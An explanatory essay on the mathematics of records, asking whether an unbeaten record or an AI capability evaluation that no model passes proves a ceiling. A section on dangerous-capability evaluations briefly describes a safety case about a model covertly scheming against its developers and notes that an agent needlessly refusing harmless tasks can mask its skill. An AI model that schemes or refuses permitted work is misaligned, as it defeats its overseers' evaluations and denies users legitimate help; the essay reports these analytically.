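# Does a long-standing record prove a ceiling? Record statistics and the limits of AI capability

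## What does it mean to say that an unbroken record marks a ceiling?

A record is the best result so far in a series of comparable results, such as the hottest day at a weather station, the longest jump at a championship or the highest score by any computer program on a test. Records have their own branch of probability theory. The statistician K. N. Chandler introduced the term in 1952, and mathematicians have since worked out, under various assumptions, how often new records should appear and how long old ones should last. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) reviews this work and its applications to stock prices, physics, biology and athletics.

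Outside mathematics, people often assume that a result nobody has beaten for many years is the best possible. When the top score on a well-known test of artificial intelligence (AI) stops rising, observers likewise ask whether the technology has reached its limit. Developers face a similar question when every AI system fails a test of some dangerous skill and they must decide whether they may treat the skill as absent.

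The argument is that because a record has stood for a long time, nothing can beat it. This requires a premise, usually unstated, that somebody would have achieved a better result by now if one were possible. Whether that premise holds depends on how many people have tried, how good they were and how likely each try was to succeed, and we can't work out any of these from the record's age.

To say that a record marks a ceiling is to make two claims, that there is a ceiling and that the record lies at or near it. The first can be true while the second is badly wrong. Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, a 1978 article on the mathematics of records, lists the hours of bright sunshine in Vancouver for every month from 1909 to 1973. The sunniest January was in 1930, with 100.7 hours, and that record had stood for 43 years when the table ended. It would still be odd to conclude that a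 Vancouver January cannot have 101 hours of sunshine. There is a ceiling, because the sun cannot shine for longer than it is above the horizon, but in a Vancouver January it is above the horizon for more than 250 hours.

### The basic terms

A result sets a **record** only if it is better than every earlier result in the same series. A tie does not count, and the first result is automatically a record. The first ten Januaries of Glick's sunshine table contain three records. The first January set one with 55.3 hours, and the next five had less sunshine. The seventh then reached 57.7 hours and the eighth 65.9, which neither of the last two matched. A change in where measurements are taken can break a series. Glick ended a companion table of rainfall at 1966 because ten separate sites in the city filed their own reports after that year. Rainfall at neighbouring sites often differed by more than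 an inch in a month, so a high reading from a new site might have reflected only the change of location.

An **attempt** is one try that could have set a new record. For Vancouver sunshine, each January is one attempt. In other fields, it is less obvious what to count. For example, a high jumper who clears a bar set below the record height has not attempted the record, no matter how good the jump was.

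Attempts are **independent and identically distributed**, or i.i.d., when they do not influence one another and all have the same chances of each result. Rolls of one die are i.i.d., but a student's attempts at the same exam are not, because the student learns from each. According to *Records in a changing world*, most of the theory of records deals with i.i.d. attempts.

A **trend** breaks that assumption. It is a change over time in the distribution the attempts come from, meaning the range of possible results and how likely each one is. Glick contrasted rainfall, which fluctuates from year to year without a lasting direction, with race times and jump heights, which improved over several decades. He noted that recruiting and training in athletics had intensified.

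The **tail** of a distribution contains the rare, extreme results. For adult height, it includes the few people who have to stoop in doorways. New records come from the tail, so its shape determines how extreme those records can be.

A **ceiling**, which statisticians also call an upper endpoint, is a finite value that no result can exceed under stated conditions. For example, two ordinary dice cannot total more than 12. A **thin tail** is easy to mistake for a ceiling. In a thin tail, the chance of higher results falls exponentially or faster, so each further step up divides the chance by at least some fixed factor. Suppose people each flip a coin until the first tails and count the heads before it. Every additional head halves the chance, so only about one person in a million would reach 20, but there is no longest possible run. Someone who watched a few hundred people play and saw a best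 run of nine could easily conclude that nine was the maximum.

### Four explanations of the same record

An unbroken record can have at least four explanations: chance, few attempts, an end to improvement, and a true limit. An invented series shows how little the scores alone do to separate them. A village fair has a shooting gallery in which targets pop up for two minutes while a counter adds up the hits. One villager shoots one round each year. Over ten years the counter shows

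61, 74, 68, 88, 79, 72, 83, 70, 81, 76.

The 88 from the fourth year has stood for six years, and villagers have begun to say that nobody will ever beat it.

Perhaps the villagers are as good as they ever were, and the chance that at least one of them passes 88 in a given round is about one in eight. Six rounds in a row would then all fall short a little under half the time, so chance is enough to explain the unbroken record.

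Or perhaps a villager passes 88 only about once in 200 rounds. In that case the 88 was a lucky score, and six rounds are far too few to expect a better one. The record's age is misleading because those six years included only twelve minutes of shooting.

The scores also fit a different history, in which the villagers practised hard for the first four years, improved, and then stopped practising. Since then, their scores have varied around a steady level that leaves them little chance of reaching 88. The trend that raised the record has ended, but nothing about the gallery would prevent a higher score if they started practising again.

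Finally, the machine may raise exactly 88 targets in a round. In that case, the fourth-year villager hit all of them, and no one can score 89, however skilled or patient they are.

All four accounts fit the same ten numbers, but they lead to different expectations about what would happen next.

| Explanation | A thousand more rounds by the same villagers | A thousand rounds by much better shooters |
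|---|---|---|
| Chance | 88 falls, almost certainly within a few dozen rounds | 88 falls almost at once |
| Few attempts | 88 very probably falls, but it may take hundreds of rounds | 88 falls sooner |
| An end to improvement | 88 may well survive | 88 falls quickly |
| A true limit | 88 survives | Many rounds tie at 88 and none goes higher |

More rounds by the same people would therefore help show whether the record stands because of chance or too few attempts, but they would do little to distinguish a stalled trend from a limit. The village needs better shooters to do that, or someone to open the machine and count the targets. Counting is the stronger method because it gives a reason for the limit that does not depend on anyone's failure to beat it.

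More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The gallery might hold 95 targets, the villagers might have stopped practising, and six rounds might be too few to expect a new record anyway. In that case scores have a true limit of 95, but that limit isn't why the record has stayed at 88.

### Three things that people call a ceiling

A ceiling is defined "under stated conditions", and much confusion comes from leaving those conditions out. In an age of horses, the speed of a message between two towns is subject to three kinds of limit. If the post office logs delivery times in whole days, with one day as the shortest entry, no courier can appear faster than one day, which is a limit of the test. The fastest relay of horses also has a top speed that no amount of organisation can overcome, which is a limit of present methods. The telegraph removes that limit but is still bound by the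 speed of light, which is a limit in principle because it holds for every method, including those that nobody has invented.

A limit of the test applies only as long as the measuring instrument stays the same, and a limit of present methods applies only as long as the technique does. A limit in principle depends only on the task itself and the laws of logic and physics, so it is the only one of the three that justifies saying "nothing can beat it" without qualification.

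AI systems often reach the limit of a test, because a score cannot exceed 100 per cent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a test as "saturated" when many AI systems score near the maximum, so that the test no longer separates them well. Two systems with nearly full marks may differ greatly in ability, just as two couriers with "one day" in the log may have arrived hours apart. The highest score achievable in practice can also be below 100 per cent if some of the official answers are wrong.

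Claims about a limit of present methods are also common. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relays a claim from Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI that scaling is hitting limits. Scaling is the practice of building larger systems and training them with more data and computing power. Even if the claim is right, it applies only to what developers can get by scaling current methods and implies nothing about what different methods could do.

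A limit of present methods is different from an end to improvement, though the two are similar and often occur together. If a method has a limit, no number of further attempts with it will pass a certain value. A lucky attempt may still break the record when performers have merely stopped getting better.

### Benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations

A **benchmark**, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, software bugs to fix or office work in a simulated company. Typically, an evaluator gives every task to a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, and checks the answers against a key or a set of automatic tests. The model's score is the share of tasks it gets right, and the record is the best score so far. Both researchers and buyers look at these scores.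 In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST mentions procurement among the decisions that evaluation reports inform, but adds that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

The definition of an attempt on a benchmark is partly a choice. The natural unit is one complete run by one model, but the same model may score higher with a better prompt, more time or access to a calculator, and each of those runs could have set a record. Ten runs by ten models are also not necessarily ten independent attempts, because the models may share training data and design and so fail on the same questions.

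A **dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as aiding a cyberattack. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington research institute, calls a capability dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm," however difficult the task is. The guide compares an actor's resources to rungs on a ladder. The actor already has some, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, and AI may add others. An explanation of uranium enrichment does very little for a person who has no centrifuges, but it may help a state that has them a good deal. Ordinary benchmarks usually test whether a model can complete a task, but these evaluations should also measure how much closer its help brings a particular actor to causing harm.

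When no model has passed such a test, the failures are an unbroken record in the strict sense, because on a pass-or-fail scale the first failure sets the record and every later failure ties it. Going from "no model has passed" to "the models cannot do it" is the same inference the villagers made from their 88.

It is open to the same doubts and to some new ones. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own, evaluators determine whether each task is feasible before any agent tries it. According to its documentation, a weak agent's failure to find a solution does not make the task infeasible, and an agent that needlessly refuses a harmless task can produce the same failed check as one that lacks the skill. Results also depend heavily on **elicitation**, the effort evaluators make, through prompting, tools or further training,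 to get a model to show what it can do. Bengio and colleagues accordingly define capabilities as what a system can do "in specific conditions". A failure under one set of conditions is direct evidence about those conditions, and applying it to others requires further argument.

Companies need that argument because their safety rules depend on it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy. The AI company Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a set of if-then commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, for instance in biology that could help create weapons, stricter safeguards apply. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced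 the associated risks. These requirements don't apply to a model that stays below the threshold, so if evaluators mistake a failure for an inability, a dangerous model may be released with safeguards meant for a harmless one. The opposite mistake wastes money, causes delays, and withholds useful systems from people who would have used them well.

Some developers go further and build a **safety case** around inability. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Google DeepMind argued in one that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that such harm would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and sufficient awareness of the model's own situation, and it used the model's results on substitute tasks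 to argue that the model did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) holds that the question is how strongly the passes and failures support the claim of inability. The reviewers also noted that the case may not stay valid, because the developer is working to increase some of these abilities to make its product more useful. A safety case of this kind should therefore state what observations would invalidate it.

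Regulators have an interest in the same question, because company frameworks of this sort have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. When a company can no longer claim that a model lacks a capability, the practical effect can be immediate. In August 2026, OpenAI responded to preliminary tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, by tightening its security controls and pausing internal work that did not meet them. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had not established that Astra could break into well-defended systems without human help, but could no longer rule it out.

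## How long should a record last if nothing is changing?

The villagers who believe nobody will ever beat 88 need some idea of how long a record normally stands. Probability theory gives an exact answer for the simplest case, in which exact ties never happen and attempts are i.i.d., so nobody improves or tires. Few real series fit this case perfectly, but it shows how old a record can become by chance alone.

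Ties never happen when results come from a **continuous distribution**, where a result can take any value within a range and the chance of any one exact value is zero. Rainfall would be an example if a gauge could measure it exactly.

### The chance that an attempt sets a record

The first attempt is a record by definition. The second is equally likely to be better or worse than the first, so it sets a record with probability 1/2. Three results can arrive in six equally likely orders, and the best comes last in two of them, so the third attempt sets a record with probability 1/3. In general, the best of the first n results is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so the probability that it comes last, making attempt n a record, is 1/n.

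Records therefore become rarer even though the performers are as good as ever, because each new attempt has more past results to beat. Adding the probabilities gives the expected number of records in n attempts:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum grows without limit, but very slowly. For large n, it is about 0.577 more than the natural logarithm of n. Glick tabulated the sum along with the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically is from its average.

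| Attempts | Expected number of records | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.17 |
| 65 | 4.76 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 2.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 3.57 |

Going from a thousand attempts to a million adds only about seven records. Most people expect more, and Glick found that even mathematicians and statisticians guess far too high for long series.

The ten scores from the village fair contain three records, 61, 74 and 88, which is almost exactly the expected number. All three came in the first four years. Ten random numbers often have their records early like this, which can look like progress that stopped.

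Rainfall is a good test of the formula because one year's rainfall has little to do with the next year's. Glick took 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver and treated each calendar month as a separate series. In each of the twelve series, he counted the record highs and the record lows, first forwards from the earliest year and then backwards from the latest, which gave 48 counts in all. Under the i.i.d. assumption the counts should average 4.76, and they averaged 4.77.

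Such close agreement is partly luck. An average of 48 independent counts would typically miss the expected value by about 0.25, and these counts are not fully independent, since each month's rainfall supplies four of them. The same exercise with the sunshine figures gives 4.67. The mathematics magazine Plus applied the formula to 256 years of British rainfall, which should contain about six record-wet years, and found that the numbers of record-wet and record-dry years were both very close to this.

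Individual series vary much more than the averages. The number of records in the Vancouver rainfall series ranged from 2 to 10. In the sunshine table, September 1909 had 294.9 hours, and no September in the next 64 years matched it. The chance that the first of 65 results remains the best is 1/65. But the rainfall and sunshine tables together give 96 record counts, so we should expect one or two in which the first result was never beaten, and there is one. Anyone who heard only about September might conclude that 294.9 hours was the limit. People talk about very old records because they are old, and a large enough collection of series will contain some by chance.

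The formula can also show that a series is not i.i.d. Glick cites Chandler's calculation that 100 i.i.d. attempts produce ten or more records less than 5 per cent of the time. A series with that many records probably has a trend.

### How long the best result survives

Suppose that n attempts have taken place and m more follow. The best of all n + m results is equally likely to be in any position. The old record survives if the best is among the first n, so its chance of surviving is

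n / (n + m).

When m equals n, this probability is one half, so the median wait for a new record is about n more attempts. The best of 20 results has an even chance of surviving 20 more attempts, and the best of 2,000 has the same chance of surviving 2,000 more.

If somebody sets a record at attempt 20, the chance that it is still unbroken at attempt 200 is 20/200, or 10 per cent. Vancouver's sunniest January was the 22nd of the 65 in the table, and a record set at that point had a 22/65 chance, or about 34 per cent, of lasting to the end. The villagers' 88 came in the fourth of ten rounds, so it had a 40 per cent chance of lasting. Chance alone can explain why both records stood.

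Because the median wait grows with the number of attempts so far, the gaps between records tend to widen. Glick gives the median waits that follow each record in an i.i.d. series:

| After record number | Median wait for the next record, in attempts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 69 |
| 6 | 183 |
| 7 | 490 |
| 8 | 1,316 |

Each wait for a new record is about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The waits grow this way even when there is no limit, so longer gaps between records don't show that performers are approaching one.

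The mean wait is infinite, as Chandler proved in his 1952 paper. The mean is the sum of the chances that the record survives at least 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on further attempts. These chances are n/n, n/(n+1), n/(n+2) and so on, and their sum grows without bound for the same reason that the expected number of records does.

Suppose many observers each follow a record set at attempt 20. If they all stop watching at attempt 200, the records will have lasted an average of about 47 attempts, counting those still unbroken as ending there. If they continue to attempt 2,000, the average rises to about 93, and at attempt 20,000 it is about 139. The most likely wait for a new record is one attempt, but the average wait never settles. Because it depends largely on how long people have been watching, the average lifetime of past records is a poor guide to how long the next one should last.

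The very long waits come from lucky records. If each attempt has probability p of beating a record, the record survives m more attempts with probability (1 − p)^m, and the mean wait is 1/p, which is finite. After n attempts, p is usually on the order of 1/n, but occasionally it is hundreds of times smaller, and these rare cases make the overall mean infinite. In the village, the first two explanations of the 88 amounted to guesses that p was one in eight and one in 200, respectively. The n/(n + m) rule doesn't require guessing p because it averages over all the values p might have.

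### Why an old record is no harder to beat than a new one

With N attempts so far, the chance that the next one breaks the record is 1/(N + 1), regardless of the record's age. Suppose two series have each had 200 attempts, and the record was set on attempt 20 in one and on attempt 199 in the other. The next attempt in each series has a 1 in 201 chance of breaking the record, so the older record is neither overdue to fall nor proven unbeatable.

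To see why, put the 200 results in order of size. The next result is equally likely to fall into any of the 201 gaps: below the lowest, between two neighbours or above the highest. Only the top gap gives a new record, regardless of the order in which the earlier results arrived. Both records have beaten 199 other results, so each has the same chance of being broken by the next one.

The same argument shows that record events are independent, so whether attempt 57 set a record has no bearing on whether attempt 58 will. *Mathematical Theory of Records* (Stepanov, 2019) credits this result to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. *Applications of the Theory of Records in the Study of Random Trees* (Devroye, 1988) states more generally that the rank of each result among those up to and including it is independent of all the earlier ranks. Knowing that attempt 57 came third so far, or last, therefore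 does not help to predict attempt 58's rank.

Independence also gives a second way to calculate the 10 per cent in the example. For a record from attempt 20 to survive to attempt 200, attempt 21 must fail to break it, then attempt 22, and so on. The chance is

20/21 × 21/22 × 22/23 × … × 199/200 = 20/200,

because every number except the first 20 and the last 200 cancels.

| Attempts so far | Chance that a record from attempt 20 is still unbroken | Chance that the next attempt breaks the record |
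|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 1 in 41 |
| 100 | 20% | 1 in 101 |
| 200 | 10% | 1 in 201 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 1 in 2,001 |

The last column shows why old records seem harder to beat. As a record ages, attempts accumulate, and the next one becomes less likely to succeed. But a record set yesterday, after the same total number of attempts, would be just as hard to beat. The chance depends only on how many attempts have been made, so a growing number of attempts per year changes how long records last.

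Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and it can fail for weather records. Schmittmann and Zia (1999), in *“Weather” Records*, describe a warm spell in Roanoke, Virginia, where temperature records began in 1934. Over nine days in late 1998, the temperature broke the record high for the date five times and tied it once. On any one date, the 65th year has a 1 in 65 chance of setting a record. If the nine days had been independent, the chance of five or more records would have been about one in ten million. But a warm spell lasts for days, so the same mass of warm air can break several records. Independence may still be a good assumption for one date over many years, even though it is a bad one for nine neighbouring days.

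### Looking back from the end of a series

People usually ask about a record's age after a series is finished, when they see that its best result came early. If nothing is changing, the best result is equally likely to fall at any position in the series. Schmittmann and Zia discuss two guesses that together suggest, wrongly, that it is most likely to fall somewhere in the middle. One is that an early result is unlikely to be the best because so many later attempts could beat it. The other is that a late result is unlikely to be the best because the record is already high by then.

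Among a hundred unrelated sports with 200 i.i.d. attempts each, about ten would therefore still have a record set in the first 20 attempts. A historian of any of those ten sports could truthfully write that nobody had matched the old champion in the last 180 attempts, and might look to the champion's training or character to explain the record, although chance would be enough to explain it.

Krug concludes in *Record theory and applications* that records can be "predicted" only backwards in time. He points out that if we know when a record was set, the previous one came on average about halfway through the series up to that point, but the time of the next record has no finite average.

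A record can still be so old that chance becomes a poor explanation. Its probability of surviving falls to 5 per cent when the total number of attempts reaches 20 times the number made when it was set. For a record set at attempt 20, that is attempt 400. Such a record casts some doubt on the i.i.d. assumption. Perhaps the later performers were worse, or the early result came from better equipment. A ceiling does not make a long-lasting record any more likely, so it is not one of the possible explanations.

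### The timing is the same with or without a ceiling

These calculations depend only on the order of the results, and every order is equally likely whether the distribution has an upper limit, a thin tail or a heavy tail.

We can replace each result with the share of the distribution that lies below it, so that a result better than 70 per cent of what the distribution produces becomes 0.7. A higher result always gets a higher number, so records occur at the same attempts. But the new numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the original results came from. The timing of records therefore follows the same law for all continuous distributions.

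The calculation in *Records in stochastic processes* leads to the same conclusion. Let f(x) be the density of the distribution at x, which measures how likely results near x are, and let F(x) be the probability that a result falls below x. Attempt n sets a record at x if it lands there and all n − 1 earlier results fall below x. Adding up over all values of x gives

∫ f(x) F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx = ∫₀¹ uⁿ⁻¹ du = 1/n,

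where u stands for F(x). The distribution disappears when u replaces F(x).

Schmittmann and Zia compared how long records lasted under two distributions. One spread results evenly between 0 and 1, so 1 was a ceiling. The other was exponential, so higher results became steadily rarer but had no upper limit. For each distribution, they simulated 100,000 series of 1,000 attempts. Apart from random fluctuations, the two sets of record lifetimes were indistinguishable. Schmittmann and Zia also proved that, for any continuous distribution, a series contains on average 1/m records that last exactly m attempts, if one counts the final record as ending with the series.

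The sizes of the records differed greatly. With the ceiling, the best of 1,000 results averages 0.999 and can never pass 1. In the exponential case, it averages 7.49 and keeps rising as attempts continue. Glick also notes that the distribution affects the sizes of records but not when they occur. Any estimate of a limit from past results therefore has to use the sizes of the top results.

A ceiling does not slow the arrival of new records, because results from a continuous distribution can come ever closer to it without reaching it. Rényi (1962), in *Théorie des éléments saillants d'une suite d'observations*, proved that the number of records in an i.i.d. series almost certainly keeps growing, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of attempts. This holds below a ceiling too, although the margins shrink. In the evenly spread example, the average distance between the record and the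 ceiling is about 0.01 after 100 attempts and 0.001 after 1,000, so detecting new records would require measuring to more and more decimal places.

An observation is evidence for a ceiling only if it is more probable with a ceiling than without one. If attempts are i.i.d. draws from a continuous distribution, a record set on attempt 20 has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to attempt 200 whether or not there is a ceiling. The record's age is therefore no evidence for or against a ceiling, however old the record is. Someone who thought a ceiling had a 30 per cent probability before learning the record's age should still think so afterwards.

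### The exception: repeated ties at the top

All of this assumes that ties never happen. That assumption fails for the total of two dice, which is 12 with probability 1/36. Once somebody has thrown a 12, nobody can set a new record, but people will keep throwing 12s, and there should be about ten in the next 360 throws. Stepanov shows that if the possible results are whole numbers up to some maximum, an endless series of i.i.d. attempts will almost certainly tie that maximum infinitely often. But with a continuous distribution, no two results are ever exactly equal, even just below a ceiling.

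Real measurements always involve some rounding, which can turn a smooth approach to a ceiling into a series of ties. *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics* (Wergen, Volovik and colleagues, 2012) gives a formula for how rounding changes the chance of a new record. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a scoreboard rounds them down to whole numbers. The highest possible score is then 99, which comes up once in 100 attempts on average. At attempt 100, the formula gives a 0.58 per cent chance of a new record, compared with 1 per cent without rounding. At attempt 1,000, the chance is only about one in 2.3 million, compared with one in 1,000, because somebody has almost certainly already scored 99 and later attempts can only tie it.

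Wergen and colleagues found that when a distribution has a ceiling and the results are rounded, the chance of a new record eventually falls exponentially, and the total number of records is finite. In this case, the ceiling affects the timing of records, so a long wait can be evidence for one. A more visible sign is that many attempts tie at the same value and none exceeds it.

Ties alone are much weaker evidence, because rounding produces them even without a ceiling. Wergen and colleagues examined 50 years of daily temperatures from 361 American weather stations, which reported in whole degrees Fahrenheit. Of the readings that equalled or beat the previous high for the date, 25 per cent were ties. Their formula for a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, gives 21 per cent. Rounding therefore accounts for most of the ties without any maximum temperature.

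A run of ties at the top is stronger evidence of a ceiling when a better result would have been likely without one. In the game where people count heads until the first tails, half of those who reach nine heads go further. If ten more people reached nine, the chance that all of them would stop there is one in 1,024, so if they all did, it would be reasonable to suspect a rule that ends the game at nine. If the coin were biased so that only one in a hundred people who reached nine went on to ten, the chance that all ten would stop at nine would be about 90 per cent, and the ties would be almost no evidence of a ceiling.

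## What if attempts multiply or performers improve?

The rule that a record survives m more attempts with probability n/(n + m) is stated in attempts, but people usually give a record's age in years. For Vancouver's January sunshine the two are the same, because each January counts as one attempt. In most human activities, the number of attempts changes from year to year and often grows.

Let n_t be the number of attempts in year t, and suppose every attempt has the same chances. The best result to date is equally likely to have come from any attempt, so the probability that year t brings a new record is that year's share of all the attempts so far:

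n_t / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t)

Suppose the village fair's shooting gallery has had one round a year for ten years. In the eleventh year, it opens to visitors who are as good as the villagers, and contestants shoot 40 rounds. Those are 40 of the 50 rounds so far, so the record of 88 has an 80 per cent chance of falling. With only one round that year, the chance would have been 1 in 11.

### Attempts that grow at a steady rate

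In 1975, M. C. K. Yang worked out what happens when attempts grow by the same fraction θ every year. He wanted to explain why athletes broke Olympic records so often. If there are n_1 attempts in the first year, there are n_1(1 + θ)^(t−1) in year t, and the total up to then is n_1[(1 + θ)^t − 1]/θ. Dividing the first by the second gives the record rate for year t:

θ(1 + θ)^(t−1) / [(1 + θ)^t − 1]

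As t grows, the −1 in the denominator stops mattering and the rate settles at

θ / (1 + θ).

If the number of attempts grows by 10 per cent a year, the chance of a new record in any given year eventually settles at about 9 per cent. With no growth, the chance would keep falling.

At the steady rate, a record survives each year with probability 1/(1 + θ), so it survives k years with probability 1/(1 + θ)^k. This follows from the n/(n + m) rule, because the total number of attempts grows by a factor of (1 + θ)^k in k years. The mean wait for a new record is now finite, at (1 + θ)/θ years, or 11 years with 10 per cent growth. The gaps between records, measured in years, no longer tend to widen.

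### Jeanne Calment's record

Jeanne Calment died in France on 4 August 1997, aged 122 years and 164 days. Nobody else with a verified age has reached 120. Medford and Vaupel (2019), in *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, used Yang's model to ask how long her record should last. They counted only ages at death, so they date the record from 1997, although Calment had become the oldest verified person ever in May 1990.

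An attempt in their analysis is a verified life of at least 110 years. They used 1,943 such lives, all ending between 1899 and 2014, from a list whose compilers require documents from early, middle and late life. The number of these deaths grew by about 6.8 per cent a year, roughly five times as fast as the world's population. Because they count only people who reach 110, better survival up to that age adds attempts to the model. The model still assumes that everyone who reaches 110 has the same chance of outliving Calment, whether they turned 110 in 1920 or 2010.

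This growth gives a steady record rate of about 6.3 per cent a year. Medford and Vaupel calculated that a record had about a 25 per cent chance of lasting 21 years, as Calment's had by then. Extending the calculation to 2026 gives 1/1.068^29, or about 15 per cent. If each year since 1899 counted as one attempt instead, Calment's record would have come on the 99th attempt and 2026 would be the 128th, so the record's chance of surviving would be 99/128, or 77 per cent.

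The longest-lasting lifespan record also shows that a record can stand for many years while facing few attempts. Delina Filkins held it for just over 52 years, but most of those years fell before 1970, when there were rarely more than one or two verified deaths above age 110 in a year. If attempts have kept growing at 6.8 per cent a year, about 85 per cent of all attempts up to 2026 came after Calment's death.

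The result depends on the growth rate, and small differences compound over three decades:

| Growth in attempts per year | Chance of lasting 21 years | Chance of lasting 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (world population) | 76% | 69% |
| 5.1% | 35% | 24% |
| 6.8% | 25% | 15% |
| 8.5% | 18% | 9% |

The model fits the earlier history fairly well. It predicts about eight records by 2014, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and there were ten. But the true growth rate may be higher than 6.8 per cent, because researchers take years to find and verify some cases. Medford and Vaupel also point out that death rates have been falling, which should make new records more frequent than growth in numbers alone would. Both points make it more surprising that Calment's record still stands.

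Calment is still the oldest verified person ever, according to Saunders's *This is the oldest person in the world alive today* (2026). The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, was born on 21 August 1909, according to Guinness World Records' *World's oldest person Ethel Caterham becomes first-ever Brit to reach age 117* (2026). Haberler's *Ethel Caterham kaç yaşında?* (2026) still listed her as the oldest on 20 November 2026. She would pass Calment in February 2032, and nobody else with a verified age can do so earlier. On her 117th birthday, she had about a 2 per cent chance of living that long, assuming a 50 per cent chance of dying each year, the figure Medford and Vaupel used for an earlier titleholder.

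Calment's record is therefore almost certain to last at least 34 years. When she died, the chance of that was about 11 per cent, which makes it unusual but not extraordinary. The chance of the record lasting falls below 5 per cent only after 46 years, in 2043. Medford and Vaupel put the chance that it would last from 2018 until 2050 at almost one in five, but their growth rate and formula give about one in eight.

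Even a much smaller probability would not point to a limit on human life. Medford and Vaupel's model gives the same chance of the record falling with or without a limit, because Yang's calculation, like the i.i.d. calculations, uses only the order of the results. This contradicts their suggestion that a limit is harder to defend when the record is more likely to fall. The dispute over a limit depends on evidence about the ages themselves. If the record lasts implausibly long, one of the model's assumptions is probably wrong. Growth may have slowed since 2014, people who reached 110 recently may have had worse chances than those before them, or the record may be an error, as some researchers have suspected.

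### Performers who keep improving

Yang's model increases the number of attempts but leaves their quality unchanged. The **linear-drift model** does the opposite. It has one attempt per period, and each attempt comes from the same distribution as the last, shifted upwards by a fixed amount c. Attempt k has the result

X_k = Y_k + ck,

where the Y values are i.i.d. Every performer is lucky or unlucky to the same degree as before, but the average keeps rising.

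Ballerini and Resnick proved in 1985 that the record rate in this model approaches a positive constant, provided that the distribution has a finite average. As performers improve, old results become less likely to beat new ones. A performance from 500 attempts ago would have needed enormous luck to match today's average. A new attempt therefore mainly has to beat recent ones, and the number of earlier results with a realistic chance of exceeding it stops growing. The condition excludes distributions with extremely heavy tails, in which a single result can be so large that a steady trend takes too long to overtake it.

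For most distributions there is no simple formula for the rate. *Records in stochastic processes* gives an exact one for the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a thin upper tail and no ceiling:

(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

With c = 0.1, the average rises by about one-thirteenth of a standard deviation per attempt. Such a trend would be hard to see in a plot of the first ten or twenty results, but it greatly raises the chance of a record later.

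| Attempt | Chance of a record with no trend | Chance of a record with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 15.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

As the climate warmed between 1975 and 2005, daily maximum temperatures at 202 European weather stations rose by only about 0.015 standard deviations a year. Yet the stations had around 40 per cent more heat records than a stable climate would have produced, which is about the increase the linear-drift model predicts.

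More attempts and better attempts can produce the same pattern of records. For the Gumbel distribution, the probability that one result is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The probability that the best of n results is below x is that probability raised to the power n, which equals exp(−e^(−(x − ln n))). So the best of n attempts has the same distribution as a single attempt shifted upwards by ln n. If the number of attempts grows by 6.8 per cent a year, the effect is the same as if results improved by ln 1.068, or about 0.066, each year. Someone who knew only the dates of the records could not tell whether more people were trying or the same number were getting better.

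### What a long gap suggests when there was a trend

Long gaps between records are normal when nothing is changing, but a long gap after a steady trend is surprising and suggests that the trend has slowed.

Suppose performers improve by c = 0.1 per attempt for 100 attempts, with Gumbel-distributed luck, and attempt 100 sets a record. If the improvement continues, each later attempt has a 9.5 per cent chance of breaking the record, and the chance that the next 50 all fail is about 0.7 per cent.

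Now suppose performers improve until attempt 100 and then stay at that level. Because earlier performers were weaker, the first 100 attempts are equivalent to only about 10.5 attempts at the final level. By the n/(n + m) rule, the record survives 50 more attempts with probability 10.5/60.5, or about 17 per cent. A gap of 50 attempts without a new record is roughly 26 times as likely if the trend has stopped as if it has continued.

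But the Gumbel distribution has no ceiling, so the 17 per cent comes from a case in which any score remains possible. Improvement might stop because of a ceiling, but also because a sport loses its funding, everyone has already adopted the best training method, or talented people go elsewhere. The gap makes all of these explanations more credible than continued improvement, but it doesn't favour the ceiling over the others.

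According to *Records in stochastic processes*, throwers in athletics set almost no new records after laboratories became able to detect anabolic drugs in urine. This was probably because athletes could no longer use the drugs without being caught. The old throws had not reached the limit of what a body can do.

### Counting records to detect a trend

In *Distribution-free tests in time-series based on the breaking of records* (1954), F. G. Foster and A. Stuart developed a formal test for trends based on counting records. As Glick recounts, they compared annual rainfall at Oxford with winning performances at the British Amateur Athletic Association's annual competitions. Record-wet and record-dry years were much rarer than athletic records.

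The **Foster–Stuart test** counts record highs and record lows, leaving out the first result, which is automatically both. In an i.i.d. series, each attempt is as likely to be a record low as a record high, so the number of highs minus the number of lows averages zero. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is

2 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

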